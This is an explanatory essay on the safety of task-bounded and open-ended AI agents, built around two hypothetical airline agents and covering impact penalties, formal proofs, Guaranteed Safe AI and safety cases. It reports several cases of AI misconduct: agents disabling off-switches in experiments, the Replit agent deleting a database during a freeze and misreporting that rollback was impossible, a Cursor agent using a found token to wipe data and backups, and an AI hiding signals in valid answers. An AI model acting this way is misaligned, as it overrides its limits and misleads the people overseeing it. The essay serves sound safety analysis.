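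Osogami (2025) warns in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that a series of individually acceptable actions can gradually move the world into an unsafe state. Thirty fare increases of 1 per cent might each pass a check, but together they raise ticket prices by 35 per cent. Longer sequences are not always more dangerous, but they can go wrong in more ways. He proposes letting an agent take T actions in a row without human involvement only after evidence shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. This is bootstrapping applied to the length of a run, and it has the same weakness, because an agent might need exactly T actions to do something that could not be predicted from shorter sequences.

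The simple formula also leaves out an advantage of long runs, which is that the agent can correct its earlier mistakes. An agent that works for a year can notice in March that it set the wrong prices in January and change them, while the refund agent never sees a case again. This helps only if the agent recognises the error and the error can still be corrected.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score they give to agents because one disaster can outweigh thousands of successes. An average could make an agent look good even if it caused catastrophic harm 1 per cent of the time. They separately measure how often agents break rules and how serious the violations are.

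### Attempts to measure irreversibility

If designers could measure how much an agent's actions close off, they could train it to avoid irreversible changes without listing every one. Researchers worked on this in the late 2010s, mostly with agents that learn by maximising a reward. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

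*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a penalty for an agent's side effects, measured against a baseline, the state that counts as undisturbed. The agent should walk around a vase instead of breaking it, but still break eggs when asked for an omelette. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With the right β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

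Their distance measure is called relative reachability. Let R(x; y) describe how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. Then:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

The penalty grows with the number of states that the agent has made harder to reach. A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. If states count only as reachable or unreachable, breaking one vase makes the four states in which it is intact unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three vases makes seven states unreachable, for a penalty of 7/8, or 0.875. Earlier measures gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the others.

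The choice of baseline also caused problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to keep a diner from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in their tests by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and projecting the later effects of both.

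Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. It penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. If Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, then:

penalty = sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

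Here λ plays the role of β, and the scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the other goals if it does nothing. The penalty applies to gains in this ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so disabling it counts as a large impact. In small grid worlds, the method reduced side effects even when the other goals were random, and in one test five random goals were enough. But the version that learned without a model of its surroundings still disabled its off-switch, because it compared only the immediate effects of its actions.

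Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe harder problems in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Doing nothing isn't always safe, they observe, because a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. They also note that a chemical plant that has to limit its total waste might choose a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen, because the penalty measures quantity rather than harm. To correct this, designers have to specify which impacts are bad, and the measure was supposed to spare them much of that work. The useful range of β may also be very narrow, with values outside it making the agent either inactive or unsafe.

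The 2023 review *Low impact agency* concluded that low impact is difficult even to define. Osogami adds that impact measures have been limited to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings. The refund agent nearly meets their assumptions, since it works with a few records and can safely do nothing. The manager agent would need a measure that covers the whole travel market, and its do-nothing baseline would be an airline whose fares nobody adjusts.

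More recent proposals for language-model agents deal with individual actions instead. Some of the systems described in *POLAR* (2026) prepare a compensating action for each step, or keep a record of steps, so they can reverse earlier steps after a failure. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined an estimate of reversibility with a rollback function and reduced catastrophic failures by more than 99 per cent, but only in two small test environments where the agent could roll back.

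Waghmare and Sufi use their classes to decide when an agent must ask for approval. They drafted a register of 536 tools and put 115 of the 203 that change anything in the irreversible class. These labels are uncertain. When one of the researchers rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant, 75 ratings matched the register and 67 were more severe. Their rule would have asked a person for approval about 1.6 times per run in 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, about as often as a rule that stopped every change to data. At that rate, an agent that runs all year could interrupt people thousands of times.

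### Plans that someone can stop partway

Researchers on task-directed AGI suggested that such an AI should prefer abortable plans, meaning plans that people can, at any moment, convert fairly quickly into ones with little impact. This is a weaker requirement than reversibility, because things only have to stop getting worse and nobody has to restore the past.

Switching off the agent isn't enough to abort a plan. If the manager agent has signed 30 advertising contracts and started five other agents, all of them continue without it. To make the plan abortable, the airline could require a 14-day exit clause in every contract, an end date on every promotion, and a stop command that also reaches the other agents. Even if testers can't judge whether the plan is wise, they could rehearse the stop in March and see what is still running a day later.

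The definition still depends on a measure of impact, and some useful plans can't meet the definition. For example, once an airline announces that it will close its island route, hospitals and employers start to make other arrangements. Cancelling the announcement a week later won't restore their trust. Exit clauses also cost money, so an agent judged only on profit would tend to avoid them.

### Deleted databases

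Agents with limited jobs have already done things that looked impossible to undo. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's production database, which holds the live data, during a freeze when it had orders to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

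The deleted data was recoverable all along, but the person who needed to know this believed for a while that it wasn't. Owners should test recovery beforehand rather than rely on the agent's account of it. Replit's chief executive announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and production databases. All three changed the agent's environment or what it could do there, but left its goal the same.

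A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database and its backups with one command while doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for trials. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

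The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send the command directly. A person who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion sent directly took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands too. The same deletion could now be undone, even though the agent's task has not changed.

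These are single incidents, but a benchmark of ordinary office work suggests that smaller errors of this kind are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 bounded tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agent made a change that nobody had authorised, such as forwarding one of two similar emails without asking which was meant. In 7.6 per cent, the change was visible to outsiders, so nobody could fully take it back. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent across models. It was about twice as high when the item was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool. The tasks contained deliberate traps, and the researchers measured whether changes were authorised, not how much harm they did.

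An open-ended agent, on the other hand, can work where every error is reversible. If the manager agent ran a simulated airline with no connection to the outside world, its goal would be just as broad, but it could bankrupt the company and start again.

### What an open-ended goal changes

These cases show that whether an agent's errors can be undone depends mainly on its permissions and surroundings, so the third premise is false if it is a claim about goals alone. A refund agent that can delete the booking database can do more irreversible harm than a manager agent in a simulation.

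But the goal affects which permissions owners can withhold without making the agent less useful. Settling refunds never requires deleting a database, so the airline can remove that access from the refund agent. It can work out nearly everything that agent needs from the nine clauses of the agent's specification. The airline would have to guess which powers the manager agent will need for a year of unplanned work. If it withholds the power to sign contracts or change fares, it removes much of the reason for having the agent. As PocketOS discovered, owners also have to check that the agent can't find the withheld access somewhere else.

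An open-ended goal also makes errors harder to notice in time. A passenger who doesn't receive a refund will complain, and staff can compare the decision with the fare rules. But if the manager agent's pricing drives customers away, the monthly report may show only a weak quarter, which the board could blame on the weather or the economy. By the time the directors agree that the strategy was wrong, the agent may have signed contracts and cut jobs to carry it out.

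The simulation avoids these problems only because it has no real customers. To benefit from what the agent learns there, the airline has to use the agent's plans in its real business. If people review each plan and carry it out themselves, they can choose plans that can be undone and stop when something goes wrong. But the agent's work then becomes a series of bounded planning tasks.

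## What mathematical proof can cover

A test shows how a system behaved on one occasion, while a proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought of. Engineers who could prove an agent safe wouldn't need 300,000 failure-free tests, or an estimate of what those tests had missed. According to the fourth premise, however, proofs can cover less of an open-ended system than of a task-bounded one.

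### What a formal proof establishes

In formal verification, engineers prove that a model of a system satisfies a formal specification under stated assumptions. The model is an exact description of how the system works, and for software it can be the program itself. A formal specification is precise enough for a computer to check every step of the proof.

Suppose a short program stands between the refund agent and the bank. The agent proposes an amount. If the amount is above 500 euros, the program passes the case to staff, and otherwise it pays. The specification is that the program never pays more than 500 euros. The program pays only when the amount is 500 euros or less, so it meets the specification for every amount, whatever the general model behind the agent writes.

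The proof assumes that all amounts are in euros and that the agent cannot send money except through the program. If the airline starts selling tickets in London, and the agent proposes a refund of 480 pounds, the program will pay out about 550 euros. The proof is still valid, but its first assumption no longer holds.

Formal verification has worked for much larger programs. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the first proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of code, or more than 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design and new research. The proofs have since grown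 to well over a million lines.

The first proof of seL4 showed that its code does what its specification describes, which rules out crashes and many common security holes. Later proofs showed that the specification protects confidential data and that the machine instructions match the verified code. In 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

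These proofs assume that the start-up code is correct and that the hardware works as described, and they cover only a single processor core. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if an attacker can make the memory chips misbehave. He adds that nobody can prove that a specification has every property its users expect, because their expectations are informal.

Proofs make a measurable difference. The seL4 project's website cites a study of C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. The researchers spent about six years of computing time looking for cases where CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, produced wrong code. They found none in its latest version, and no other compiler they tested did as well.

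Heiser also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work, unless engineers could split the system into parts and verify each separately. That alone would make the manager agent harder to verify, even if somebody managed to write its specification.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

According to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This theorem is usually the basis for the common objection that computer scientists have already proved verification impossible.

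Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program will ever pay more than 500 euros. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P without access to the bank and then pays 501 euros. The new program overpays if and only if P finishes, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so a procedure that detects overpayment in every program cannot exist either.

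The theorem applies to procedures that must give the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove that one program is safe, as they did with seL4. A verifier can also answer "don't know", and the airline can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. The airline would reject some safe programs this way, but it only needs one that passes.

Rice's theorem also applies to narrow programs. The program in the argument makes a single payment and has no broader goal, yet no general procedure can decide whether programs like it overpay. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that open-ended systems are harder to verify than task-bounded ones.

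Designers can also avoid part of the problem by writing programs that are certain to stop. They might allow the refund agent 20 tool calls per case, each with a time limit, and pass the case to staff once the agent has used them all. Researchers have worked out an upper limit on how long the seL4 kernel's operations can take.

If a program always stops and its inputs have a limited length, a computer could in principle answer any question about its behaviour by trying every input. Trying every input is impossible in practice for the refund agent, because there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100.

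The manager agent could also have a guaranteed stop, such as a timer that switches it off at the end of its year. But an agent can do a lot of harm before it stops. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and backups with one command.

### What neural-network verifiers prove

The general model inside both airline agents is a neural network, a very long calculation whose parameters are numbers set during training. Nobody wrote it to meet a specification. Verifiers can still prove one useful type of statement about such networks, namely that the output stays within a defined range for every input in a defined set. For example, they might prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for a certain photograph even if every pixel changes by up to 1 per cent.

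The basic method is to track the range of possible values through each step of the calculation. If an input x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3. The ranges become too wide when the same input takes several paths. If two parts of the network each pass on x and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can split the input range in half and handle each half separately, which narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each round of splitting doubles the number of cases, so 20 rounds produce more than a million.

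In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe how seven tools competed on 25 sets of neural network verification problems. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing if it ran out of time. One of the largest networks was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and at least four of the tools entered that part of the competition. Some open language models have around a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem even at the competition's scale.

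Besides size, another difficulty is defining a useful set of inputs for a proof to cover. For a photograph, "every image close to this one" is a useful set because small changes to the pixels leave it looking the same, but refund requests have no equivalent set. "I accepted the voucher" and "I never accepted the voucher" differ by one word but should lead to different decisions, while two passengers can make the same request in entirely different words.

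Checking the model's text also misses what the airline cares about, which is what happens after the agent sends that text to a passenger or a payment system. Some verifiers can cover effects outside the network when the surroundings are simple. For example, given equations for how a car moves, they can prove that a network controlling it will keep a safe distance for a certain time. To prove something similar about an agent's conduct, engineers would need a description of the people and systems it deals with.

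### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build such descriptions for AI systems in general. Under their proposal, a system would come with a numerical safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
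- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The AI itself can remain opaque, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications are graded from 0 to 7. Level 2 is a set of rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets, and level 7 is a complete account of everything people want in every context. "Do what the board intends" would be at level 2. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the verifier scale, and strong guarantees begin at level 8 out of 10.

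A proof about a long job is more exposed to errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 for both airline agents. The guarantee is then 99.98 per cent for a refund case with 20 steps, but only about 61 per cent for the 50,000 decisions in the manager agent's year. The refund agent takes more steps in a year than the manager agent, but its errors seldom spread from one case to another. In practice, ε would also be higher for the manager agent, because a travel market is harder to model than a set of booking records.

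For the refund agent, engineers could turn part of the specification into a formula. If the payment program pays amount a to card c for booking b, then:

a ≤ 500, a ≤ price paid for b, c = card that bought b, and b has no earlier refund

The world model only needs to include the booking records and the payment system, and the proof is a longer version of the one for the 500-euro limit. But the formula doesn't guarantee that passengers get the money they are owed, because a program that refused every payment would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what the agent tells passengers, or how it decides whether somebody has "accepted" a voucher.

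The same method could prove that the manager agent never signs a contract worth more than 50,000 euros. The agent might still split a 90,000-euro advertising deal into two contracts. Engineers could add a limit per supplier, but the agent might then divide the deal between two suppliers with the same owner. The table shows what a proof would have to describe for several claims about the two agents.

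| Claim | What the proof has to describe |
|---|---|
| The refund agent never pays more than 500 euros | The payment program |
| The refund agent never pays an impostor | The payment program, and who is really writing |
| The manager agent never signs a contract above 50,000 euros | The signing program |
| The manager agent's fares never drive away a fifth of its customers | Customers, rivals and the wider economy |

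How much a proof can cover depends mainly on whether the claim is about the airline's own programs and records or about people outside it. The two spending limits are therefore about equally easy to prove, although one of the agents is open-ended, and the claim about impostors is hard to prove even though settling a refund is a bounded job. The manager agent is still harder to verify as a whole, because far more of the harm it could do depends on how other people react.

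Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety specifications become harder to create as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. They also doubt that people could write an accurate enough world model by hand for a system that deals directly with the world economy, so they suggest using AI to help build one.

### The dispute over modelling the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered faults in the computer's design, but not the landing or a short circuit on the way down.

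Dickson also thinks that the most worrying uses of AI are far too complex to model. He argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body, which nobody has.

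Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such objections apply to a stronger claim than the proposal makes. The proposal counts an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, so it doesn't require certainty. The world model can also be deliberately cautious instead of exact, for example by stating only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and there is no need to simulate a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

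She adds that a guarantee can be useful even if it covers only a short time. A system could run under a powerful AI controller as long as a verifier can show that, for the next few steps, a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety.

Dickson argues that weak guarantees are of little use against catastrophic risks. Few people would call a DNA-making machine safe if it might produce a dangerous virus 1 per cent of the time. He also expects that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need a model almost as detailed as a near-certain guarantee would.

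Ammann's reply shows that a world model can be useful without being exact, but the more cautious the model, the less engineers can prove with it. Suppose they want to prove that the manager agent's new fares won't drive away a fifth of its customers. The most cautious model would allow customers to do anything, including all leaving at once, so the engineers could prove nothing about how many would stay. To prove anything useful, they have to assume something about customers that might be false. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that a cautious model can be both correct and informative enough to prove any significant safety property.

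He also complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed settings to show that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann does limit its scope, considering it suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open. By that standard, only the refund agent's payments are a good candidate for proof, since its conversations with passengers are also in natural language.

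ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into developing the approach. Its programme set out to show AI running real operations, such as supply chains, under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had been designed partly to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, in case developers kept dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA concluded that developers were releasing them anyway.

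In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building mathematical tools, and that it now considers early international agreement on the approach less likely.

None of these reasons is that physical modelling failed, so the change of direction doesn't prove the critics right, but it has removed the funding for some demonstrations that might have refuted them. Some of the earlier work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Dickson also worried about how someone who receives a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them, and the revised plan treats this problem as unsolved.

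### Answers that anyone can check

For some tasks, people can check an AI's answer without proving anything about the AI. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking a suggested answer of 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. That check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician or an untrusted AI.

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that users need to trust only a small core program and can check exported proofs independently. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean appeals to mathematicians partly because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

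AI systems can now produce such proofs in large numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. This seems to be a percentage of problems, not manuscripts, because *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that 162 manuscripts were checked in Lean, which is 44 per cent of 372 but 22 per cent of 722.

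For those results, mathematicians don't need to know how the model works or whether it tends to make mistakes. Experts still have to read the rest, as usual. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in advanced mathematics.

Lean can confirm that a complete proof establishes its formal statement, but a mathematician still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the original problem. This is the difference between verification and validation, and it arises even in mathematics, where the original problems are already very precise. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the new results matched the original problems.

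Checkable answers are also a counterexample to the simplest version of the fourth premise. An AI told to keep proving new theorems has an open-ended goal, but a computer can check each theorem it proves. No computer can prove that a letter of condolence to a passenger's family is kind, even though writing one is a bounded task. However, checking the theorems wouldn't reveal whether the mathematical AI had broken into another company's computers to get more processing power.

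A correct answer can also carry hidden influence if there are many correct answers. Suppose an AI proposes a crew schedule, and a checker confirms that it obeys all the rules on working hours. If 1,024 schedules would pass, the AI's choice among them could carry ten bits of information, perhaps as a signal to another AI. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This could work for a refund whose amount follows exactly from the fare rules, but not for a year's business strategy, which has no single right answer.

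### What changes when proofs become cheap

Cost used to be a strong argument against formal verification. When verifying 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years, few companies would have considered it for a refund system. That argument is now much weaker. De Moura reports that by March 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs had translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's mathematical results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

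At such prices, the airline could afford proofs for much of the ordinary software around both agents, including the payment program and the controls on who can read a booking. Proofs may help more with the manager agent, because it can change the website's code. The airline could require the agent to submit a proof with every change, for instance a proof that no visitor can see another customer's details. A small checker would reject any change without a valid proof, so the property would still hold even if the agent rewrote the site every day. Much of the manager agent's work that once seemed too changeable to verify could then be verified.

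Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications easier to get right. If the agent writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, it may choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. For example, a site could satisfy "No visitor can see another customer's details" while including everyone's details in the page's public source code, if the formal version defines "see" to cover only what the page displays. Somebody has to read that definition and notice the gap. In the revised plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and says that people will have to audit these carefully. AI can help by looking for cases that a specification fails to cover. But if the manager agent submits 50 changes a day, each with a new specification, people may not be able to keep up.

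World models also remain hard because a proof about a model does not show that the model is accurate. An AI could write a detailed model of the airline's customers in an afternoon and prove that an 8 per cent fare rise on the island route satisfies every requirement in it. The proof would not show how the islanders will respond. The airline can learn that only from past behaviour or by trying the new fare, and past behaviour is a poor guide if no airline has charged that much on the route.

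New concepts make proofs harder to check even in pure mathematics. Before Lean can check a proof in a new field, someone has to define the field's concepts in Lean, and a mistaken definition can turn a deep theorem into a trivial one. Mathematicians can usually agree on the right definition after some work. Suppose the manager agent invents a new kind of ticket, such as a subscription whose price depends on how often the customer complains. The airline's staff would have to agree on what would make it unfair before anyone could start on a proof that it is fair.

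## What a safety case needs to know about the system

Specifications, tests, recovery plans and proofs each support different claims about an agent. Before the airline deploys either agent, someone has to combine those claims into a reason for accepting the risk. Engineers in many industries do this with a safety case. The fifth premise is that they have less to base a safety case on when the system chooses its own uses and settings.

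### Claims, evidence and argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely used definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to be about a particular application in a particular environment. The writer of a safety case therefore has to know what the system is for and where it will operate.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after disasters of their own, such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988. Regulators who use safety cases set goals and let companies show how they meet them, because fixed rules can fall behind a fast-changing technology.

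A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Suppose the airline claims that the refund agent pays the wrong card less than once in 100,000 requests. It might offer three supporting claims:

- The payment program pays only the card named in the booking. The evidence is a proof about the program.
- Fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests concern a booking that names the wrong card. The evidence is an audit of past bookings.
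- The agent can't move money except through the payment program. The evidence is an inspection of its permissions.

If all three are true, the main claim must be true as well. Without the third, the argument would have a gap like the one at PocketOS, where a coding agent found an access token on disk and used it to delete the database.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want every step of the argument to be this tight. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in assurance, so they ask reviewers to write their doubts into the case. For example, a reviewer might ask what happens if the passenger's bank has cancelled the card. The airline must then refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

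Safety cases can still become mere paperwork, as a review found after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because the method seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the development of a critical system, such as an autopilot, in eight steps. For the refund agent, the steps might look like this:

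1. Describe the environment, including the booking records, the bank, the passengers and the staff.
2. State what the system should achieve there. Passengers who are owed a refund should receive it within seven business days.
3. Analyse the hazards, such as an impostor asking for someone else's money.
4. Write safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates. The agent may pay an impostor no more than once in 100,000 cases.
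5. Validate those requirements by checking that a system that met them would avoid every hazard or reduce it enough.
6. Specify how the system will work. The agent proposes a payment, and a separate program makes it.
7. Build the system and verify that its specification and the finished product meet the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the safety case.

Engineers repeat these steps because a remedy can create new hazards. For example, a fire-extinguishing system can fail. If the refund agent passes doubtful cases to staff, overworked staff may start approving all of them.

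According to Bloomfield and Rushby, machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult because engineers don't know in detail how a learned system works. General models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult, because developers who build a model as a component for many applications can't describe the environment or hazards of any particular one. The people who build each application have to do that.

The airline can do it for the refund agent, because it knows its own fare rules, passengers and bank. With the manager agent, the airline is in much the same position as the model's developer. It has chosen the general area of work, but the agent will decide whether to sell package holidays or start a subscription scheme. Each has its own customers, laws and ways to go wrong.

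### What causes aircraft accidents

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification (step 7). All the accidents are attributed to failures in validating requirements (step 5), sometimes along with failures in earlier steps or in the organisations responsible. Yet the industry's verification methods are fairly elementary, mostly code review, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof.

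The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an extreme example. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. The requirements did not account for a fault in this one sensor, so the software could meet them and still crash the aircraft.

Proofs that take little effort to produce would help mainly with step 7, where aviation already has a good record. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. They say it explicitly covers only steps 1, 4 and 7, and leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the safety case itself, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps.

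Verification still matters despite this record, which comes from aircraft makers who spend a lot of time and money verifying software they understand. Nobody has a comparable record with opaque models, so an airline agent could fail at verification as well as at the steps where aircraft software fails. But if writing the right requirements is the hardest part even for an autopilot, it will probably be harder still for the manager agent, whose owners disagree about what they want.

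### Which hazards people can foresee

To find hazards, engineers can take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking what would happen if the output were a lie, biased or offensive. This is quick for the refund agent because it has few outputs. It might pay an impostor by mistake, lie by inventing a fare rule, or show bias by refusing refunds to passengers with foreign names more often than to others.

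They argue that people can anticipate the hazards of a specific function from the function and its setting. For a general-purpose system, they would have to consider every function someone might give it and every place someone might use it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that engineers who know a system's purpose can estimate how serious its hazards are, and so how dependable it has to be. By contrast, they say, it is hard to specify or check correct behaviour for general agents that do office work such as customer relationship management, although these agents' failures can have serious consequences. This description nearly fits the manager agent's job.

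The hazards of management are well known, so at least some hazards of an open-ended system in that role can be foreseen. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same role. Human managers have misled customers, fixed prices with rivals and hidden bad results, and the airline could usefully list all of these hazards before the agent starts.

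However, to prevent each harm, engineers also need to know how it could happen. The manager agent might fix prices by emailing a rival, or its pricing might gradually adapt to a rival's pricing agent without any message between them. A rule against contacting rivals would prevent only the first. The refund agent could also cause harm in more than one way, but it has far fewer ways to do so because it has few tools.

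Giving a system specific functions doesn't guarantee that anyone will analyze it properly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from playful conversations on Twitter. In less than a day, malicious users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company should have anticipated this.

The people analysing a narrow job can also misunderstand its setting. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how nurses in intensive care give drugs by drip. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may have to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI that always followed the procedure would delay urgent treatment. The airline's refund staff may depart from the written rules for good reasons too, and their records might not show it.

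Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its owners want. Safety engineers also look for harm that a system may cause while working as intended. If the board wants higher fares on the island route and the manager agent raises them, patients may miss hospital appointments even though the agent understood and obeyed its instructions. "Do what the board intends" is therefore not enough as a safety requirement.

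### Limiting where a system may work

Engineers can make these steps easier by restricting a system to an operational design domain. For a self-driving car, the domain might include motorways in clear weather and exclude city streets and snow. Engineers then need to analyse only the hazards inside the domain, but they must also show that the car detects when it is leaving the domain and hands over control or stops safely.

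Khlaaf proposed in 2023 to extend operational design domains, which specify the conditions a system is designed to operate in, to AI in general. Khlaaf considers the risks of general models intractable to evaluate without such a domain, because the models have so many possible uses. Under the proposal, developers would assess the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation already works this way, since regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard procedure for "generic" vehicles.

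*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that every use of AI would benefit from a stated domain. One of its examples is a model that looks for welding defects in images. Richard and colleagues (2026) suggest that a safety case for a military agent could begin with the claim that testers have specified a bounded mission for it.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" for agents that work in companies. The envelope includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, and how independently it may act. A certificate ties the evidence to one version of the agent, so the certificate doesn't automatically apply to an updated version.

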